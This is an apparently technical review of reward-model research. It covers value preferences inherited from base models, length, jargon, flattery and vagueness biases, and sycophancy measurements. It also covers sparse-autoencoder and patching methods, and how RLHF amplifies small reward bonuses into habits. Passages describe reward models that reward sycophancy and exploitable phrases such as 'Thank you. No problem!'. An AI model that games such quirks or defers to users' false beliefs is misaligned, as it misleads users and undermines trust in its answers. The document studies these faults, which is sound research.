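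On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts. This suggests that word familiarity alone doesn't explain the differences, because it would raise the same words' ranks under both kinds of prompt.

The effect had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If both groups follow a normal curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models favoured communion words over agency words, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included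 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The evidence for other values is weaker. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference stayed in the same direction, so those results may reflect familiarity with the words.

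To find the source of the main contrast, the researchers compared the probabilities that two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts before any reward training. The contrast was already present, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the original versions that had only learned to predict text.

They then treated the difference between the two language models as a reward, much as DPO allows. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, then log(q/p) is, up to a constant and a scale, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Used alone, this measure gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever write. A token that Gemma writes once in a trillion answers and Llama once in a billion gets 6.9. The researchers therefore weighted the measure by the token's average probability:

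score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The same rare token now scores almost zero, while a token that Gemma writes 2% of the time and Llama 50% of the time scores 0.84. Among the roughly 85,500 tokens that both models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, so increasing size alone is unlikely to remove it.

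### How much preference data reduces the difference

Published reward models can differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from the same Llama and Gemma models, keeping the preference pairs and all training settings identical. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, a public collection, and another used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection.

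In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first measurement. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, then stayed about constant. The Llama-based model had moved towards words such as "families" and "marriages", and the Gemma-based one towards words such as "choice", but the gap did not close. Across all the runs, the number of pairs mattered more than the choice of collection, which made little difference. The researchers conclude that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

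That figure applies to one pair of base models and one contrast between values. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and training on 106,000 preference pairs did not close the gap between them and the others. Two published reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, though their developer had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities. The controlled runs trained only a small set of weights added to the base models. Training all the weights might remove more of the inherited preference, but the experiments did not test this.

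The result fits the earlier finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that reward models with different pretraining seeds diverge on new text. Preference data probably contains few pairs about the greatest thing in the world, so the labels barely constrain how a reward model ranks "love" and "freedom", and the ranking depends mostly on the base model. Collecting pairs whose responses express different values may therefore be a more efficient remedy than collecting more pairs of the usual kind.

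### Do one-word answers reveal anything about real ones?

Chatbots rarely answer in one word, and a reward model's scores for isolated words may have little relation to its scores for paragraphs. All 54 prompts in the later study still asked for a single word. The 2025 paper by Christian and colleagues offers the main reply to this objection, a set of searches for longer answers.

These searches adapt greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm other researchers designed to find jailbreaks. It starts with a string of tokens, uses the gradient of the score to find promising replacements, swaps a token, and repeats. For the "greatest" prompt, it found strings of two and three tokens built around "LOVE" and "LIFE" that scored above 9, compared with 4.6 for the best single token. When the researchers dropped the request for one word and asked for the best thing ever, a longer search produced ungrammatical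 praise of authentic love. Strings of code fragments again scored lowest.

Strings containing "Jews" were among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompts. A low score is right when the prompt asks for the worst thing in the world, but the two results together suggest that the model penalises any mention of Jews, whatever the answer implies about them.

These searches partly answer the objection by showing that the preference for love, the dislike of code and the penalty on a group's name are not limited to one-token answers. But the reported searches all used the same Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters, so they cannot show that Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ in their values when scoring longer answers. Christian and colleagues describe the evidence that the findings generalise as preliminary. The strings are also unlike anything a policy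 with a KL penalty would produce. The EloEverything comparison covered all ten models, but its entries average only about two words. Exhaustive token search is therefore useful for finding possible biases, but it is a poor way to estimate how much they matter in ordinary answers.

### Changing one attribute of a real answer

A counterfactual test changes one attribute of a realistic answer and measures the change in score. Simply comparing answers that have the attribute with answers that lack it is less reliable, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. For example, if unhappy film reviews contain more typing errors than happy ones, a reward model that penalises errors will seem to penalise unhappiness.

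Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, but language models tidy up other things even when told not to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this problem with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typing errors to 30% of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. A simple comparison of the two scores would wrongly attribute the whole two-point rise to the change of first letter.

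The solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it started with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions, both free of errors, gives the correct effect of zero. The method works if the language model makes the same incidental changes in both directions, and if the effect of those changes on the score doesn't depend on the attribute being tested.

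On several leading reward models, length appeared to have a much larger effect in simple comparisons than with double rewriting. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They add that the quality of a rewrite is a matter of judgement. Length is particularly difficult to test because it is hard to make an answer longer without adding information or padding.

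### Length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Even a correctly measured effect is not necessarily a fault, because people may like the attribute too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) therefore collected human judgements of the same pairs of answers it used to test four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data. For each of five attributes, it took 100 questions and used double rewriting to make two versions of an answer to each, one with more of the attribute. Three people judged each pair.

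The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people did in 33.7%. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people did in 20.9%, so the models did not favour jargon but rejected it much less often than people did. They also chose vague answers, which touch on many points without explaining any, in about 61% of pairs, much more often than people did. Both the models and people strongly preferred structured answers, such as lists, and they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The structure result is less certain than the others, because the appendix has an instruction about removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be.

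The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. They had learned roughly how often people accept flattery but not when people accept it, so comparing overall rates is not enough. Three general language models acting as judges did worse, choosing flattery in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

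The training data may partly explain these biases. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. A small imbalance like this could teach a model that jargon signals quality. To test a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues added an unwanted attribute to rejected answers and trained the models further on the new pairs. Disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, and rose by 4 to 5 points for structure and flattery. With only 100 pairs per attribute, chance could easily explain all of these changes except those for vagueness and jargon. The improvement shows that more training can reduce these biases, but not that the original imbalance caused them.

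### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected, so it is no longer safe to assume that reward models favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2. They paired a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct one, and then with a wordier version of the correct one that averaged 477 words instead of 171. An older model, based on DeBERTa, was much more likely to score the correct answer above the wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models were less likely to do so when it was wordy, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

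All five models penalised expressions of uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged, which is the opposite of what users need. This resembles the crowd workers' bias towards assertive texts, but the experiment does not show that the models learned it from raters.

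To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question and compared how the reward model ranked the same answers with and without the suggestion. They used only questions on which the model had ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
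| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes closest to simply deferring to the user, since it nearly always accepts a correct suggestion and usually accepts a wrong one. DeBERTa abandons a correct answer in 40% of cases even when the user suggests the same answer, so its errors seem to come more from the presence of extra text than from deference to the user.

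Fein and colleagues also found that scores depend on the correct answer's position in a list of options, and on how closely a text resembles the writing of particular language models. Resemblance accounts for about 1% of the variation in how rewards rank on average, but 4–16% for some combinations of reward model and writing style. Most of the tests used questions with definite answers, so they provide weaker evidence about advice or creative writing. The researchers could reduce the biases about length, doubt and position by editing the models' internal activity, but not the one about agreeing with users.

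### Looking for biases nobody has listed

All these tests require someone to suspect the attribute in advance. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead have a language model propose possible biases and repeatedly refine them. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often gives higher scores to answers with redundant spacing and to answers with made-up content. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach from OpenAI that uses reinforcement learning to convert a reward model into a readable rubric.

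A plausible explanation of what a reward model favours can still be wrong, so He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test each explanation by editing the answers. If the model favours step-by-step instructions, adding them to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing them from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. The researchers used the results to train language models to write better explanations.

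Across three reward models, 38–48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both checks, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o without this training and 19–23% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. A quarter would pass if each rewrite moved the score up or down at random. More than half of even the best explainer's proposals were wrong or unconfirmed. The checks also compare each rewrite with the original text, so they are subject to the error that double rewriting corrects. If the language model also improves the text in other ways as it rewrites, additions will look more effective and removals less harmful than they are. Requiring proposals to pass both checks reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

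Applying the method to the reward model RM-Mistral-7B turned up six superficial habits that may raise scores. They include padding, repeating the user's own details, using formal wording, replacing "can" with "should", and giving a precise range of uncertainty. The last of these need not conflict with the penalty on doubt, since "80–90% confidence" sounds more expert than "I'm not entirely sure".

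He and his colleagues then added these habits to rejected answers and trained RM-Mistral-7B on the resulting pairs. Its accuracy on a benchmark of superficially attractive answers rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting these biases accounted for less than a third of the gain.

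## Looking inside reward models

Exhaustive token search and edited answers show which texts a reward model scores highly, but not how it computes those scores. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also study its internal activity. Reward models seem easy to study this way because they output a single number, rather than a probability for every token in the vocabulary as a chatbot does, and the last step in computing that number is a weighted sum. Preference pairs also provide ready-made contrasts between a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

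### Splitting a score into contributions

Most language models are transformers, and so are the reward models that developers make from them. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token's list separately. Both parts read the stream and add their output to it. After L layers, the stream at the last token is therefore a sum,

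h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L,

where e is the list the token started with, and a_k and m_k are what the attention part and the MLP of layer k added.

The score is r = w · h + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Substituting the sum for h gives

r = w · e + w · a₁ + w · m₁ + … + w · a_L + w · m_L + b.

Each term is one part's contribution. A model with 32 layers has 64 of these terms, plus one for the starting list. If a part contributes 1.5 to the chosen answer's score and 0.5 to the rejected one's, it adds one point to the gap between them.

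Real models rescale h to a standard size just before the weighted sum. The scaling factor is fixed for any one answer, so the split stays exact. But the factor depends on all the parts, so replacing one part slightly changes the contributions of the others.

An SAE allows a similar split into features. It rebuilds the activity as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c, where fᵢ is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to the stream, and c is a constant. The score is then

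r = f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · c + b + w · (h − ĥ),

where ĥ is the rebuilt activity. Suppose a feature for step-by-step instructions has w · d = 0.4. If its activity is 2.0, it adds 0.8 to the score. Researchers can compute w · d for every feature without running the model on any text.

Ignoring the last term, the part of the score that comes from the SAE's error, makes the split approximate. Even a small error can change the score if it points along w. The formula also applies only to the final state. A feature in a middle layer can affect the score through all the layers above it, and w · d doesn't include those effects.

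### A test on two reward models

Nadaf (2026) released *reward-lens*, a software library for interpreting reward models, in April 2026. Its tools are built around the weight list w. Nadaf tested them on two models based on Llama 3, each with about 8 billion parameters. One was a Skywork reward model that gives a single score, and the other was ArmoRM, which rates answers on 19 named objectives and combines the ratings. The test used about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench per model: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

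Nadaf applied the final weights to the residual stream after every layer to find where the preference appears. The table gives depth as a fraction of the network, measured where the gap between the two answers first reaches half its final size. The rank correlations come from a separate patching test.

| Type of pair | Depth, Skywork | Depth, ArmoRM | Rank correlation, Skywork | Rank correlation, ArmoRM |
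|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Average of tested pairs | | | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the Skywork model, the preference can first be read with the model's final weights at about layer 29 of 32, though earlier layers may already hold the same information in another form. In ArmoRM, this depth varies much more from pair to pair, which Nadaf attributes to the model's many objectives. But ArmoRM weights its objectives differently depending on the prompt, while the library used a plain average of all 19, so the measured depths describe a score that the model doesn't compute.

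The last MLP was also among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness, in both models. This evidence alone would suggest that the preference comes from the last few layers.

Nadaf then checked the contributions against activation patching. For each of the 64 parts, the library replaced its output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one and measured the change in score. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched and −1 that they were reversed. Contributions therefore did not predict causal effects. On the helpfulness pair for Skywork, the last three MLPs contributed most, but replacing the first MLP had the largest effect.

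### How a large contribution can matter little

For example, suppose an early part E detects that an answer has clear steps, but adds nothing to the score directly. When E's signal is present, a middle part P adds 3 points. A later part Q then adds 1 point, plus 0.9 for every point by which P's contribution falls short of 3. The answer scores 4.

Replacing P's output with one that contributes nothing raises Q's contribution to 3.7, so the score drops by only 0.3. Replacing E's output leaves both P and Q contributing nothing, and the score drops by 4.

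| Part | Contribution | Drop in score when replaced |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 4.0 |
| P | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Q | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two rankings are opposite, but both columns are correct. P's contribution is how much the score would drop if P's output changed while every other part's output stayed the same. With patching, the later parts' outputs can change as a result.

Nadaf attributes the negative result to redundant paths through the network, but redundancy can't be the whole explanation. Only the rescaling and the weighted sum follow the last MLP, so no later part can make up for replacing it. If the last MLP supplied several points of the gap, swapping its output at the last token should have changed the score by about that much, but Nadaf reports effects near zero for the late MLPs that contributed most.

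One possible reason is that the last MLP contributed similar amounts to both answers. Another is that the library copies activity position by position, and only for as many tokens as the shorter text has. If the rejected answer is shorter, the last token of the preferred answer keeps its own activity, and replacing the last MLP's output at earlier tokens can't affect the score.

The largest effects also look suspicious. Replacing the first MLP's output changed the score by 30 points, although swapping in the entire rejected answer would change it by only 6.4 points on average in the helpfulness pairs. The patch replaced activity at every token, so it probably left the network in a state that no real text produces.

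The correlations also come from only six runs, because patching all 64 parts took about 30 minutes per pair and Nadaf did it for one pair of each type in each model. The 695 pairs support the results on depth and contributions, but not the correlations. At the reported speed, one GPU could patch all 695 pairs for one model in about two weeks. This is also a single-author study of two models from the same family. Contributions and causes are distinct by definition, but how much they differ in real reward models is still largely unknown.

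### Features that fooled a reward model

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, was an early attempt to find features inside a reward model rather than in a dataset. It describes sparse autoencoders for six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF, with about 32,000 features per layer. Using the 2,000 pairs with the widest score gaps, it estimated every feature's effect on the score, then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time to measure their effects directly.

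Some of the features pointed to answers that exploited the reward model. One group of features responded to a thank-you followed by "No problem!". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a statement that Paris is the capital of France raised its score substantially. Answers to four factual questions also scored much higher when the assistant conceded that it was wrong and the user was right. Other features lowered the score for web addresses, repeated text and the phrase "I don't know".

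Removing these features moved the scores in the expected direction but usually left part of the difference unexplained. Features for film titles and famous names did not lead to any successful manipulation. The SAEs for later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed the activations less accurately, which is a problem if the final layers contribute the most.

A commenter asked whether the SAEs were necessary, since developers already find such faults by reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they share and editing new answers to test the guess. The author replied that features help researchers form hypotheses and isolate effects. For example, someone who shortens an answer may also remove its final full stop, which the features would reveal. The study did not compare the two approaches, so it doesn't show that SAEs find more faults or work faster.

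Another commenter counted phrases in the training data. When a web address beginning with "https://" appeared in only one answer of a pair, that answer was rejected in 940 cases and chosen in 199. This imbalance was an obvious source of the penalty, but always preferring the answer without the address would be wrong in 17% of these pairs. The commenter suggested that the model might score web addresses more appropriately in ordinary answers than in the study's artificial ones. The author thought the reward model was simply weak and would have been very surprised to find the same faults in ChatGPT's reward model.

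### Building the reward from features

Newer work puts the SAE inside the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a Llama 3 model off at half its depth, attached the first half of an SAE and computed the score directly from its features. The score of their model, SARM, is

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its learned weight. This split has no error term, because the model never rebuilds the original activity. It also closes the gap between contributions and effects for the features. No later layer can respond when a researcher removes one, so the score changes by exactly that feature's contribution.

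The design did not reduce accuracy. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than any other model in the 2025 comparison, including a Skywork model that scored 71.8. Smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained SAE with a random layer of the same size lowered the largest version's score to 68.4, so training the SAE helped.

A complete list of contributions is still hard to read. The largest version has 65,536 features, and up to 192 of them can be active for one answer. GPT-4o described the features after seeing texts that activated them, and some descriptions fit poorly. The texts for a feature described as "ethical considerations" include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The texts for a feature described as derogatory and offensive include advice to live frugally and use aliases. A developer who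 raised the weight on "ethical considerations" might mainly be rewarding polite closing lines.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested whether they could control the model by multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores for safe answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. The rise was guaranteed because the score is a weighted sum, so the informative finding is that the feature was active mainly on the intended answers. They did not check the feature's description by adding or removing the described content in an answer and measuring the change in the feature's activation.

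*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) asked people and GPT-4o to rate how relevant 500 features of a reward model were to safety, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings were identical for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points, so GPT-4o can replace people for this kind of rating. But both judged each feature by the texts that activated it, so their agreement does not show how the feature affects the reward model's score.

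### When random directions work almost as well

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE in a way that needs less computation. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses an existing SAE to pick 256 directions in the model's activity. Half belong to features active more often in chosen answers, and half to features active more often in rejected ones. A small network then computes a score from the strength of the activity along each direction. The table compares this input with three alternatives, using Gemma 2 9B as the language model.

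| Input to the small network | Accuracy on SafeRLHF | Accuracy on Red-Teaming | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected SAE directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activity of the SAE features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The full internal state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions have no meaning a person could describe, yet their accuracy was within three percentage points of that of the selected directions. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a reward model relies on the features its developers have named. The language model's activity holds so much information about the answers that almost any broad sample of it predicts the labels well. The experiments did not change an answer or remove a feature to test what any direction represents. SparseRM's score also doesn't split neatly into a contribution from each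 direction, because the small network has a hidden layer that combines them.

Liu and colleagues defend the selected directions on other grounds, arguing that they hold up better on text unlike the training data. When they used the reward models to filter training data for a policy, the policy did 0.3 to 1.2 points better with SparseRM than with the version that used the full internal state. The gains are small, and the comparison did not include random directions, which might have been just as robust.

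In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) demonstrate another risk of selecting features by comparing good and bad answers. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions to reasoning problems and trained an SAE on a language model's activity as it read them. A selected set of features separated the two groups with a score of 0.79, compared with 0.005 for all the features together, on a scale where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means perfectly distinct ones.

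Differences much simpler than reasoning quality could explain the result, although the features looked like signs of good reasoning. Boxed final answers appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier given only a solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether it had a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. One that used words and short phrases reached 0.75 on held-out text. An SAE trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all, which suggests that the first SAE had partly overfitted to the particular examples.

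Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that something other than reasoning quality is involved. The estimate of 0.70 varied widely between subsets of the data. Removing the answer-formatting words barely affected the word-based classifier, so the two groups must also have differed in other wording, perhaps because they covered different problems.

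The study used a language model's activity rather than a reward model's, but the same risk applies wherever researchers choose features by comparing groups. For example, *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) proposes training SAEs on a reward model that scores reasoning steps, finding features that distinguish steps with undeservedly high scores from normal ones, and correcting the score for those features. If the two groups also differ in length or completeness, the correction could remove a legitimate part of the score. Comparing equally long and complete answers to the same problem would reduce this risk.

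### Naming the objectives in advance

Developers can avoid guessing what features mean by choosing the objectives before training. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM from eight datasets that rate single answers on named qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They kept an existing reward model's network fixed and trained a final layer to predict ratings on 19 of these qualities.

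A second network, the gate, reads the prompt and gives each objective a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose answer A scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while answer B scores 0.4 and 0.9. On a programming question with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.45. On a question about a dangerous activity with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.80. A developer can see that the ranking changed because safety had more weight, which wouldn't be visible from a single score.

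Most of the objectives were strongly correlated with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple so that the correlation disappeared on the UltraFeedback dataset. This removes the average bias on that dataset, but answers to a particular kind of prompt may still score higher or lower because of their length.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built from and 89.3 for a model with more than 40 times as many parameters. Zhang, Shi and colleagues list ArmoRM at 66.5 on the harder RewardBench 2, seven points below SARM.

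ArmoRM's names have a firmer basis than SARM's descriptions, because each objective was trained to predict ratings of the quality it is named after. But the names describe the ratings, not how the model computes its scores. If raters gave confident answers high marks for correctness, the correctness score would reward confidence. The gate is also opaque, because it is a network with three hidden layers that learned from preference pairs how to weight the objectives. It may give an objective more weight because of something else that the objective measures. And a preference that none of the 19 objectives covers, such as a liking for "Thank you. No problem!", could only affect the score through an objective named after something else. Zhang, Shi and colleagues add that ratings on many qualities are expensive to collect. SARM needs only ordinary preference pairs, but its developers have to work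 out afterwards what it learned.

### What patching can establish

Three papers from 2026 examine how reliable patching results are. They test ordinary language models, but researchers use the same methods on reward models.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether an effect measured for one part of a model still holds after another part has changed. Patching one part at a time generally can't answer this, because a later part B recomputes its output when researchers replace the output of an earlier part A, while A keeps its original output when they replace B's. They never measure the score with A's output changed and B's held at its original value, or with both replaced by outputs of their choice.

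The remedy is to run those two missing cases. With Y for the output in each case, the four-point contrast is

T = Y(both replaced) − Y(A replaced, B held) − Y(B replaced) + Y(neither replaced).

If T is zero, B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. In the earlier example, with P as A and Q as B, the four scores are 0, 1, 3 and 4, so T = 0 − 1 − 3 + 4 = 0. When Q is held in place, the contributions of P and Q add up, and replacing P lowers the score by its full contribution of 3. The earlier drop was only 0.3 because Q's response offset the rest. Two extra runs would therefore let a researcher distinguish redundancy from a part that doesn't matter.

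Kadu and colleagues also found that the measured effect of one part of a model can stay nearly the same when an earlier part is changed. In a known mechanism in the small language model GPT-2, changing an earlier part typically altered a later part's effect by 2.6% of its usual size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits they had set in advance. They could not tell whether unrelated parts of the network would behave differently, because most of those effects were too small to measure reliably.

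Attribution patching, which the LessWrong post used to shortlist features, uses the slope of the output to estimate the effect of replacing each part's activity. This is faster than running the model again for every part, but it is approximate. Unlike the exact split of a reward score, the slope takes the later layers into account. The estimate is inaccurate when the output curves. If the slope is 1 and the activity changes by 2, the estimate is 2. With a curvature of −0.5, the second-order correction is ½ × (−0.5) × 2² = −1, so the real effect is closer to 1.

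*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the layers after the replaced part and proposes adding this curvature term. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important parts ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. The correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14. On Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 19.8% to 8.4% in a task about names, and to 3.5% with the replacement split into five steps. In a task about facts, the same model's error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%, even with five steps. The uncorrected method still found the important parts well in some cases. In the names task on GPT-2, it identified 19 of the 20 attention heads with the largest effects. It is therefore reasonable to use it to choose candidates if researchers then patch them properly, as the LessWrong author did.

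Researchers often want to identify a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that produces a behaviour. They test a proposed circuit by replacing everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size that automated methods had found in language models. In 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better standard score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

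They attribute the wrong rankings to the replacement signals, which give the remaining parts inputs they would not normally receive. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 of them, a restoration that corrected the ranking on one set of prompts also corrected it on another. Because they tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, this shows that the replaced signals can cause a wrong ranking, but not that a researcher would know which signals to restore. The wrong choices also usually had a small effect, lowering accuracy by one or two percentage points on average when the replacement signals came from other prompts.

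Patching a reward model can show that replacing a part changes the score on the tested pairs, but not that the part's description is right, that the part would matter as much if others changed, or that a set of parts is the whole mechanism. To show that a "step-by-step" feature causes a preference, researchers would need to add and remove steps in real answers and check that the feature's activation changes. They would then need to remove the feature and check that the score gap shrinks more than it does when they remove random features. SARM would suit this test because the effect of removing a feature is known exactly, so only the feature's description remains in doubt.

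## How training on a reward produces behaviour nobody compared

Knowing exactly how a reward model scores answers is not enough to predict what a policy trained on it will write, because that also depends on the starting model, the weight of the KL penalty, and how close training gets to the ideal policy. The policy can also develop habits that show only across many answers, while raters judge answers one pair at a time.

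### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points to any answer that contains the phrase "Great question!". Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with the phrase would beat an otherwise equal answer 57% of the time. To distinguish this advantage from chance, a researcher would need about 180 pairs in which only one answer has the phrase. If the phrase appears in 1% of answers, about 2% of random pairs qualify, so the researcher would have to collect around 9,000.

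The ideal policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(0.3 / β), where the odds are the chance that an answer contains the phrase divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| KL penalty weight β | Odds of the phrase multiply by | Share of answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 80% |

With β = 0.1, the phrase goes from appearing in one answer in a hundred to one in six. Raters didn't ask for this increase, because they never compared a model that uses the phrase often with one that uses it rarely. A mild preference among raters could become a conspicuous habit in the model this way, like the habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins.

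Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters, so doubling the bonus has the same effect as halving β. Developers can double the bonus without meaning to. Under the formula Pukdee and colleagues derived for best-of-N data, every score gap doubles if the chosen answers are the best of three samples rather than the best of two. The bonus would then be 0.6, and with β = 0.1 the phrase would appear in 80% of answers. A second round of training with the same reward and penalty, starting from the first round's policy, would also bring the share to 80%.

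These figures assume that training reaches the ideal policy, that the bonus is the same for every prompt, and that the starting model uses the phrase equally often in good and bad answers. The calculation shows how strong the effect can be, but it is not a forecast for any particular model.

*Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* reports that repeatedly training models on their own outputs did not generally amplify their traits, though there was early evidence of amplification for a few, including bliss and misalignment. Models that developed a strong trait also tended to become less coherent, which would make the problem easier to notice. This trade-off was weaker with DPO. A model that only imitates its own answers has no reward favouring the trait, so the usual lack of amplification is compatible with the calculation above.

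### When training makes a model more sycophantic

The same arithmetic applies to sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r / β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. The ideal policy changes the share of agreeing answers by

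p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀).

Training therefore increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p · (1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost always corrects the user, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely protected from this increase. This protection is limited because, as in the example of the phrase, a large enough reward advantage can raise a behaviour's frequency from 1% to 17%.

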